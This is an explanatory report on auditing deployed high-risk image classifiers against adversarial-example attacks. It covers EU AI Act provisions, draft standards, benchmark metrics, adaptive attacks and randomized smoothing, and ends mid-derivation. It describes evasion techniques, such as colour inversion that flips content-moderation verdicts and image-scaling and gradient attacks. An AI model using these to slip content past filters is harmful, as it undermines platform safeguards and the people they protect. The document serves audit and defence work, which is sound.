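# Auditing deployed high-risk AI systems against hard-to-detect input attacks

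## What is a stealthy input attack, and what does it mean to audit for one?

Many organisations use machine-learning systems to check faces, read road signs, sort medical scans or screen uploaded pictures. An attacker can often make such a system give a particular wrong answer by altering its input. Computer scientists call the altered input an adversarial example. The change is a stealthy input manipulation if the people or monitoring software meant to notice it are likely to miss it. Auditing for these attacks means judging whether the evidence shows that the deployed version of a system withstands them. This matters most for high-risk systems. In EU law, that term covers the categories listed in the AI Act. Elsewhere, it loosely means any system whose errors can seriously harm people.

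In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial services that websites use to screen images: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They sent each service 1,000 images from a pornography dataset, kept those it flagged as unsafe, altered them and sent them again. Inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" for 43.97% of the images that Amazon's service had flagged, 8.11% for OpenAI's and 6.29% for Google's. The researchers did not need to know how the services worked internally.

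This result shows that deployed systems make wrong decisions, but it is weak evidence of stealth because a human moderator would spot a colour negative at once. To study what people notice, *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) put participants in a simulated workplace where tampered pictures made an image classifier misbehave. When asked which part of the setup was at fault, most participants pointed to the images. Yet only 9% noticed the visual noise left by the tampering, and only two people said outright that someone had interfered with the pictures. Even after learning of the attack, participants had trouble telling tampered images from clean ones.

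A convincing study has to test the attack against both the AI system and people. For fake login pages, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) says a researcher has to show first that the page gets past a working detector, and then that it still fools the person it targets.

### The altered input, in symbols

Adversarial examples are older than the current generation of AI. Researchers demonstrated them against spam filters in 2004 and against neural networks in 2013, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), whose taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is the nearest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. The standard definition is short. Let x be an input such as an image, written as a list of pixel values, let y be its correct label, and let f be the classifier. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness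 with Training-time Canaries*, define an adversarial example x′ by three conditions:

x′ = x + δ,  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  f(x′) ≠ y

The attacker adds a change δ (delta) to the input, keeping the size of δ within a limit ε (epsilon), called the perturbation budget, so that the classifier gets the altered input wrong. The limit is commonly applied to each pixel separately. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8/255, a pixel of brightness 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. In face recognition, the first goal means avoiding recognition and the second means passing for somebody else. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that achieved both.

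The definition includes a budget because without one an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog and call the new label an error. Keeping δ small is a rough substitute for a human judgement that x′ still shows the same thing as x. Eyeglass frames exceed any small per-pixel limit, as do the black and white stickers that researchers put on road signs to mislead a sign classifier, but a passer-by may not find either suspicious. Conversely, *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people rate altered images, found that people easily picked out images that earlier work had called imperceptible. It collected more than 30,000 ratings of attacks that drop the size limit and aim for a natural look instead. How noticeable an alteration is should therefore be measured with people, whatever the value of ε.

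Stealthy input attacks are easy to confuse with tampering with training data, which NIST calls poisoning. Poisoning happens while the model is still learning, whereas a stealthy input attack leaves the model alone and alters what it receives in use, which NIST calls evasion. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the finished model the same pattern to trigger the error. An auditor who tests only with altered inputs and does not know the pattern has little chance of finding a backdoor.

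The other is ordinary bad conditions, such as blur, poor light, a worn sensor or a population of users unlike the one in the training data. Blur can be an accident or an attack, and Alecci and colleagues used it as one of their attacks. If random blur causes an error in one image out of a hundred, the operator can expect about one error per hundred blurred images. But an attacker who can test alterations beforehand will choose one that works. A good score under random noise is useful, but it doesn't measure how well the system withstands deliberate attacks.

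### Stating who the attacker is

The claim that a system "withstands attack" has a definite meaning only when it comes with a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and means.

NIST sorts attackers' goals into three kinds: disrupting a service, making it produce wrong outputs, and extracting private information from it. Stealthy input attacks belong to the second kind. Attackers also differ in knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send inputs and read the answers. Many real attackers fall between the two, for instance because they know which published model a product builds on. Access varies too. One attacker may be able to edit an image file on its way into the system, while another can only stand in front of the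 camera. An attacker's means are the resources and kinds of change available to them, such as the number of trial queries, time, skill and the perturbation budget.

The published tests differ widely on these dimensions. Alecci and colleagues assume an attacker with no inside knowledge and seven ready-made image transformations. Jung and Szyller assume one who knows the model, its defences and the mathematical signal that guided its training, but who may change each input only within a fixed budget and may not touch the training data. Few criminals match the second description. NIST studies such attackers anyway because they show how a system performs in the worst case, and because a defence that only works while it stays secret may not work for long. NIST also notes a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. The remedy is to test with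 an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence.

### The model and the system around it

In deployment, the classifier f is one part of a larger system. A camera or scanner produces the input, software crops and resizes it, the model returns scores, a rule turns the scores into a decision, and in many settings a person reviews the result. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole system as the subject of the audit, because failures can come from interactions between the parts as well as from the model.

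The workplace experiment illustrates this. Image-scaling attacks exploit the resizing step, so that the tampered picture shows one thing at full size, where a person sees it, and another after the software shrinks it for the model. A tester who feeds already-shrunk images straight into the model will miss this attack. In 2018, two fraudsters exploited a Chinese face recognition system to defraud the tax authorities. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) lists the case as a "Camera Hijack Attack" and classes it as black-box. The label suggests that the fraudsters got in through the camera, which testing with faint pixel patterns would not have covered.

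Decision rules matter just as much. Google's service returns a likelihood on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so Alecci and colleagues had to choose a cutoff, and they counted "likely" or above as unsafe. A website that used a different cutoff would have a different attack success rate with the same model.

The surrounding parts can also help the defender. An attack on a physical object has to work despite the camera's limits and changes in distance, angle and lighting, and many patterns that work on a digital file will not. A reviewer may also catch what the model misses. A result for the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the system's vulnerability, and there is no general rule for converting one into the other.

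### From a test result to an audit conclusion

A test measures how many altered inputs, out of the number tried, produced the wrong output on a certain date and under certain conditions. An audit has a wider purpose, which Owotogbe and colleagues describe as judging whether the collected evidence is adequate for a stated objective and making the limits of that judgement explicit. This fits long-standing practice outside AI. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which concern an organisation's policies and processes, define an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. They list testing as one way to obtain evidence, along with observation and measurement.

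Auditors separately choose how much to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. At the higher levels, auditors check more claims directly, aiming to rule out deception as well as honest error. The proposal excludes companies that only deploy other firms' models, so it does not cover a hospital or a border agency, but graded assurance could be applied to them fairly easily.

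Researchers do not always distinguish audits from tests. Jung and Szyller call their method an audit, but by ISO's definition it is a test. They plant a few deliberately mislabelled examples, or canaries, in the training data, train the model, and measure how small a change to the input restores the correct label. In one setting, 91.10% of the canaries that the model had learned flipped back within the permitted size of change, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. The gap suggests that average scores can hide weak spots, although canaries may be fragile because their labels are false. The method also requires training the model afresh, so an outsider cannot apply it to a system already in service.

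An auditor judges a robustness claim, which is a statement that an identified system keeps a stated behaviour under stated conditions. The acceptance criterion is the result, fixed in advance, that the system must reach to pass. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when its images contain random noise of a given severity. A claim about stealthy attacks needs more detail. The following example and its numbers are invented.

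| Part of the claim | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.1 of a scan-sorting product as installed at one hospital, with its resizing software, its threshold for urgency and the radiographer who checks incoming images |
| Behaviour | A scan that the system correctly marks as urgent keeps its mark after alteration, or the radiographer reports it as suspect |
| Conditions | The attacker wants urgent scans to lose their mark, can edit the image file before it arrives, can submit 500 trial images, cannot see inside the model, and may change no pixel by more than 4/255 |
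| Acceptance criterion | The behaviour fails in fewer than 1% of attacks, with one attack on each scan that the system marked correctly beforehand |

Suppose that a laboratory attacks 400 scans and the system fails on three. The failure rate is 0.75% and the system appears to pass, but an auditor would still have to examine the test. A system with a true failure rate of 1.5% would produce three or fewer failures in about 15% of such tests, so this result does not rule out a rate that high. The laboratory may have tested a different version from the one in use. The radiographer may have known about the test and looked harder than usual. The attack may not have accounted for the step that resizes the scans. Any of these problems could lead the auditor to conclude that the evidence does not yet support the claim being audited, even though nobody disputes the count.

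A single successful attack would not refute this claim, because the claim allows for some failures. Jung and Szyller contrast such claims, which rest on observed results, with certified ones. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated range can alter the output for a given input, so one counterexample within that range would refute it. The guarantee applies only within that range, so a certificate for small pixel changes to the model's input does not cover an attacker who replaces the camera feed.

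### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the usual levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to the system and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internals, such as its parameters and intermediate calculations, and can train it further. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about the model and its context: documents, code, training data, deployment details and the results of tests run by the provider, the organisation that develops and supplies the system.

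The terms "black-box" and "white-box" describe both attackers and auditors, but an auditor's access need not match the attacker's. An auditor assessing a threat from black-box attackers may still want white-box access, because it makes the search for weak points faster and more reliable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the least an auditor should have, since it gives concrete evidence about the system being audited. Casper and colleagues would agree that it is useful but would say it is not enough. In the hospital example, queries alone could produce the three failures in 400, but the auditor would have to see the deployment records to find out whether the laboratory had tested the version that the hospital runs.

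## What do the law and draft standards require to be tested?

In the hospital example, the system passed if fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded. That threshold was made up for the example, and EU law does not set an official one. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them against adversarial examples, but it does not specify which attacks to test, how large an alteration to allow or how many attacks may succeed. European standards bodies are drafting a standard that should provide more of the testing method.

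### Accidents and attacks

The main provision is Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its first paragraph requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of all three and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*). Later paragraphs deal with accidents and attacks separately.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in themselves or their surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which can include backups. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists attacks that providers must address "where appropriate", including adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

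This description is broader than the mathematical definition because it sets no perturbation budget. The change doesn't have to be hard to see either, so even a colour negative of an image would fit. The wording is less clear about who counts as an attacker. A job applicant is allowed to upload a CV, so lawyers could argue over whether an applicant who doctors one is an "unauthorised third party".

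The duty to test comes from Article 9, on risk management, since Article 15 does not mention testing. Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand. EU law therefore requires something like an acceptance criterion, but the provider chooses it. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for, which an auditor can then check.

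Lawyers and engineers use "robustness" differently. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the terms in Article 15 with those used in machine-learning research. They conclude that legal "robustness" (paragraph 4) roughly matches what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, meaning that a model keeps working despite noise or a change in its data, such as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Resistance to deliberately altered inputs, which researchers call adversarial robustness, belongs to legal "cybersecurity" (paragraph 5). A laboratory report with "robustness" in its title could therefore be evidence for either paragraph or both, so an auditor has to check what the laboratory did.

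Nolte and colleagues trace the split to the European Commission's first draft of the Act in 2021. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds had treated resistance to attack as part of technical robustness, and one of the Act's introductory recitals still does. The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, by contrast, counts both accidental and deliberate threats as cybersecurity matters. Under the AI Act, the same blurred image could fall under paragraph 4 if a dirty lens caused the blur and under paragraph 5 if an attacker did.

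### How resilient is resilient enough?

The Act does not define an "appropriate level". Nolte and colleagues infer from other articles that providers must consider the system's purpose and the current state of the art, and may leave some risk if it is acceptable. They think this is sensible for attacks, because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to defences. But the state of the art advances, so a level of protection that was appropriate when a system went on sale may no longer be so two years later.

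They also note that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. They think this sets a slightly lower standard for attacks, which providers control less than they control faults in their own products. This reading is reasonable, although regulators cannot yet enforce these duties and may read them differently. It would oddly require providers of the systems discussed here to protect more against a smudged camera than against someone trying to deceive the system.

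The Act doesn't define "consistent" performance either. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much a score such as accuracy varies over time, with low variance counting as consistent. An auditor would need to check the score itself too, because a system that fails against 40% of attacks every month would count as consistent. It is also unclear whether "lifecycle" means only the period when a system is in use or everything from design to retirement.

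The Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results. This would bring cameras and preprocessing software into the assessment. But component tests alone could miss attacks that exploit how components interact, as image-scaling attacks do. Nolte and colleagues mention this interdependence as a challenge.

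*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to specific checks. It lists four checks for accidents and reliability, including stress tests and deliberate fault injection, but only one for "robustness to attacks", red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The check is whether anyone carries out adversarial testing, so a provider could satisfy it with a weak test or a bad result. Buscemi and colleagues present their framework as a starting point and note that the field has no standard methods for comparing results between systems.

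### Which systems, and from when?

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two main ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including some biometrics, hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside assessment.

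The duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Lawmakers delayed them mainly because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not change Article 15 or Annex III.

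Many systems already in service will have longer to comply, and some may never have to. The Act will apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council clarified that this exemption covers a type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An auditor of a deployed system should therefore find out when its type first went on sale and what the provider has changed since.

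Three limits on coverage matter for stealthy input attacks:

- **Identity verification.** Annex III covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from a crowd. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, according to the text in Statewatch's *Annex I: High-risk systems under the AI Act*, which reproduces Annex III. A gate that compares a traveller with a passport photo is therefore not high-risk under the biometrics heading, although people have an obvious motive to deceive it.
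- **Fraud detection.** Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. A bank's credit score can be high-risk while the software that looks for forged applications is not.
- **Vehicles.** Cars have their own type-approval laws, under which authorities approve a model of vehicle before it goes on sale. These laws are in Section B of Annex I, and Article 15 does not apply directly to products in that section. The amending law's recitals expect the separate vehicle laws to adopt matching requirements "in due course". A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of such systems in the meantime.

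The amendment also moved machinery into Section B. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

Providers can also argue that a system listed in Annex III should not count as high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) call this a "filter", which does not apply to systems that profile people. Providers make this judgement themselves, but they must document their reasons and register the system, and national authorities can ask for the documents.

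### Who checks?

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems the provider does this itself, which the Act calls internal control. For others it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated and that has certain rights to see data and models.

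Article 43 prescribes internal control for all the Annex III categories except biometrics. This procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", in the text reproduced by Springlex, a website of EU legislation. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore choose the attacks, run the tests and judge the results without an outsider's approval. This may not count as an audit, because ISO's definition of an audit requires independence.

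The rules for biometrics depend on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a provider who follows one meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*, a biometrics provider may choose to assess its own system, called internal control, if it has applied these standards in full or followed common specifications, which the Commission can issue. Otherwise it needs a notified body to assess the system. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

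Medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I go through the assessment their own product law prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements added. If the product law lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, they can still do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems.

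| Use of AI | Does Article 15 apply? | Who assesses it under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a face in a crowd | From 2 December 2027 | The provider or a notified body, depending on the standards applied |
| Matching a traveller to a passport photo | Not under the biometrics heading | Nobody under that heading |
| Ranking job applicants | From 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Scoring creditworthiness | From 2 December 2027 | The provider |
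| Detecting financial fraud | Not under the credit heading | Nobody under that heading |
| Sorting scans, if device law requires an outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 | Usually a notified body |
| Reading road signs in a type-approved car | Not directly | Nobody; vehicle law has its own approval process |

The German engineering association VDE explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. This exception matters for systems that providers retrain regularly, because a result from before retraining may not hold afterwards. The Act separately requires logging and the reporting of serious incidents.

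A high-risk AI system can also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the security rules that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets for products with digital components. This applies only so far as the manufacturer's formal declaration covers the Article 15 requirements. An auditor who receives such a declaration should check whether it covers adversarial examples or only ordinary software security.

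### What is in the draft standard?

*prEN 18282* (2026), a draft standard from the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is intended to support paragraph 5. Its stated scope is organisational and technical solutions for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, against threats ranging from training-data poisoning to adversarial examples. This is wider than paragraph 5, which mentions only technical solutions. The draft is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution achieves its goal.

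The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The word "small" makes this definition narrower than Article 15's description. Printed eyeglass frames fit that description but are not obviously a small perturbation. The draft's separate definition of model evasion may close this gap, because it covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, whatever the size of the change. A provider who tested only small pixel changes would be relying on the narrower definition.

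Four principles govern how to apply the draft, as CEN-CENELEC sets them out:

1. It is for systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, but others can use it too.
2. It deals with AI-specific security risks and adds to conventional cybersecurity, data governance and human oversight without replacing them.
3. Techniques are not equally mature for every kind of system. If one is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation.
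4. Nobody can eliminate all the risks. The aim is proportionate mitigation based on evidence, without a guarantee against every attack.

The third principle gives providers a good deal of discretion. A standard probably can't avoid this, because the available tests differ so much between, say, images and CVs. But two providers could both follow the standard after doing quite different work, and an auditor would have to read their justifications to compare them.

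The second principle could leave a gap. Nolte and colleagues propose counting a weakness as AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with rules written by people. An image-scaling attack probably isn't AI-specific, because the resizing software would pass the wrong picture to a rule-based program too. The same is true of hijacking a camera. Paragraph 5 still covers both as attacks on the system, but a provider who followed only the AI standard might never test for them. The draft leaves the security of the underlying computer infrastructure to other standards.

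Free samples of the draft include its contents list and many of its definitions, but not its clauses on testing. The contents list shows a clause on verification and testing, with a section on adversarial testing. That section has headings for identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and "attacker knowledge assumptions". Further headings cover the points in a system's life that trigger testing, "composite and red-team testing" and acceptance criteria. The structure is promising because it covers most of what a robustness claim needs to specify. For instance, a requirement to state the attacker's knowledge would make it easier to spot a provider who had tested only against attackers who know nothing about the system.

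According to the contents list, the section on acceptance criteria and the next clause both start on page 39, so the criteria take up less than a page. That leaves little room for separate pass marks for faces, scans and job applications.

### Where do the standards stand?

The standard is late; the Commission's original deadline for the AI Act standards was 30 April 2025, according to Nolte and colleagues. In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and address the comments in the next version. The first edition of a standard could therefore be published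 with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

CEN-CENELEC submitted prEN 18282 for consultation on 7 May 2026. In Germany, the standards institute DIN (2026) took comments until 15 July. The draft's catalogue entry lists the consultation as the latest stage and gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, less than eleven months before the first legal deadline. The standard can create a presumption of conformity only after the Commission lists it in the Official Journal. According to its cover, the draft is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice.

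The standard for paragraph 4 is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* records that work on a separate robustness standard, planned as EN 18229-5, began on 4 August 2026. A different working group is responsible for it, so the standards keep the law's division between accidents and attacks. The delay could also affect who checks a system. Even after the cybersecurity standard is ready, a biometrics provider may be unable to choose internal control until standards or common specifications exist for the other requirements.

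Outsiders have limited influence over this process. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How does US guidance compare?

NIST's taxonomy of attacks is voluntary, requires no testing and sets no pass mark. A tester could still use its detailed account of attackers to write a threat model, which is difficult to do from the Act alone.

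The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has more influence over what companies do. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell a device that uses AI, and lists model evasion among the security threats to consider. FDA guidance is not binding, and this draft sets no maximum attack success rate either. Still, a manufacturer of scan-sorting software that needs FDA permission can expect reviewers to ask about such threats before the product goes on sale. Under the AI Act, a provider of hiring software will not have to show its test results to any outside body at that stage.

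## How do academic benchmarks measure robustness, and what do their scores mean?

The AI Act lets providers choose their own metrics, and many will probably start with the ones researchers already use. Robust accuracy is a standard academic measure of how well an image classifier resists small, deliberate changes. Researchers take a public set of labelled images, fix a perturbation budget, attack every image within that budget, and report the share of all the images that the model still classifies correctly.

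Most published scores come from three datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cars and dogs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. None of them is a collection of medical scans, job applications or passport photos.

### How the attack and the score work

The attack is a search. A model's loss is a number that measures how badly its output fits the correct label, so the attacker looks for the change that makes the loss as large as possible. In the notation used earlier, with L for the loss, the attacker wants to

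maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Nobody can try every possible change to even a small image, so most attacks use the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss. The usual method, projected gradient descent, changes the image a little in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Jung and Szyller used 20 such steps for their standard tests.

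Suppose a model classifies 9,400 of 10,000 test images correctly when they are clean and 7,000 when they are under attack. Its robust accuracy is 70%. The attack success rate is 2,400/9,400, or 25.5%, because researchers usually count only the images that the model classified correctly when clean. In a draft international standard on statistical testing, 24029-3, ISO/IEC (2025) suggests measuring the share of inputs that the model misclassifies under a fixed maximum change. Read literally, that gives 30%, including the 600 images that the model got wrong without any attack. All three figures describe the same test, so an auditor should ask for the counts behind a percentage.

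A low attack success rate can make a poor model look good. Jung and Szyller tested several defences on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. One was adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Attacks succeeded on 41.31% of the images this model had classified correctly, compared with 14.80% for a model trained with another method, CROWN-IBP. But the CROWN-IBP model classified 35.94% of clean images correctly, while the adversarially trained model classified 84.22% correctly. Under attack, the CROWN-IBP model would get about 31 out of 100 images right, and the adversarially trained model about 49.

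A successful attack gives the tester an altered image that demonstrates the failure, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust on that image, because the search may have missed a change that would have worked. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy for that set of images. In the example, a better attack could lower the score from 70% to 60% without any change to the model.

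### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Researchers used to test their own defences with attacks they chose themselves, which made the results hard to compare. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, was an attempt to fix this. According to its website, there are more than 3,000 papers on the topic, and it is still unclear which approaches really work. The ranking scores its entries with AutoAttack, a set of four white-box and black-box attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. AutoAttack needs no tuning by the tester. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in a large study, AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness scores from the original publications.

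In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The table shows the leader in each ranking. The attack success rates are calculated from the two accuracy figures.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.60% | 75.28% | 19.6% | 99.50% |
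| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40.4% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% | 91.00% |

The budgets measure the size of a change in two ways. A per-pixel budget, written L∞, lets the attacker change every pixel a little. A budget on the total change, written L2, limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels to one value, about 25 levels to each of 100 values, or about 8 levels to each of 1,000 values.

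The scores therefore depend heavily on the task. At the same budget of 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 model classifies three quarters of the images correctly, while the best CIFAR-100 model classifies fewer than half correctly. ImageNet looks easier than CIFAR-100 partly because its benchmark allows attacks only half that budget. A provider's claim of "75% robust accuracy" means very little unless it includes the dataset, the budget and the attack.

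The RobustBench ranking has also stopped changing. The newest model Bunzel found there dates from 2024, and all four leading models come from a single paper from that year. Better models may exist that nobody has submitted.

Bunzel mainly examines how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust. On ImageNet, where he could match every defended model with an ordinary model of the same design, the defended models were on average 8.52 percentage points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100 the average gap was 17.47 points, though many of those comparisons used an ordinary model of a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the same one. He points out that a buyer told only that a defended model has 84% clean accuracy cannot tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten. For a hospital, the loss would mean more misread scans every day in return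 for protection against an attack that may never come. An audit report should give both the clean accuracy and the loss from the defence, since a provider could otherwise pass a robustness test by making the product less accurate in ordinary use.

### Why early defences looked stronger than they were

Many early defences scored well because they interfered with the attack's search for harmful changes. If a defence makes the gradient useless, an attack that relies on the gradient gets stuck, even though such changes still exist within the budget. Robust accuracy goes up, but an attacker who searches differently can mislead the model as easily as before.

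In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on this effect, and developed attacks to get around it. The developers of all nine had said that their defences withstood white-box attacks, but had offered no mathematical guarantee.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. It can include a step whose gradient does not exist or is computed incorrectly. It can add randomness, so that the gradient differs each time. Or it can run the input through a network many times in a row, which makes the gradient explode or shrink towards zero. Some of these steps have legitimate uses, so an ordinary product might contain one and get a falsely reassuring score even if nobody tried to cheat.

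The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defence being tested. When Jung and Szyller tested a defence that adds random noise to each image, they averaged the gradient over eight noisy copies. Adaptive attacks became the norm after 2018, but they did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They conclude that testers have to tune each attack to the defence by hand.

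A checklist cannot replace this work either. Researchers identified five signs that often appear when a defence owes its score to obfuscated gradients, and it became common to treat a defence with none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, because the signs do not cover every case.

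RobustBench is more optimistic about standard attacks. It accepts that adaptive tests have been very useful, but says they take a lot of time and by definition cannot be standardised. It argues that a fixed attack can estimate robustness accurately in most cases if the ranking restricts which kinds of model may enter. It also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a score as suspiciously high, and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved against each model.

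The two positions are compatible for research models, but the restrictions are a problem for audits, because an auditor has to test the product as it is, including any random or unusual steps. A fixed attack is a sensible start, and if it often succeeds, the auditor may not need anything else. If it fails, someone still has to study the defence and try to break it. That may take less effort now than it did in 2020. Jung and Szyller cite work by Yao and colleagues (2021) on discovering adaptive attacks automatically. They also cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini in which, according to its title, fixing one line of code breaks a defence called Sabre, so reading the code carefully can matter as much as computing power.

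### A guarantee from random noise

Certificates avoid this contest between attacks and defences because they rest on proof. The best-known certification method for large image classifiers is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how large a change to the input the method can guarantee against.

The method builds a voting system from an existing classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) whose spread is σ (sigma). A small deliberate change to the input has little effect because the random noise is much larger.

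Let p be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, over all possible noise. If p is above one half, the vote cannot change for any alteration with a total size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the values lie on a bell curve with a spread of 1. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies are labelled "car". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The smoothed classifier will still output "car" after any change with a total size below 0.64.

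The proof is based on the worst case. Altering the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier, among all those that label 90% of the original cloud "car", would lose the most votes from the shift. That classifier divides the space with a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share of "car" votes after the shift is Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A change of size 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to about 75%. The guarantee ends at 0.64, where the share reaches 50%. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

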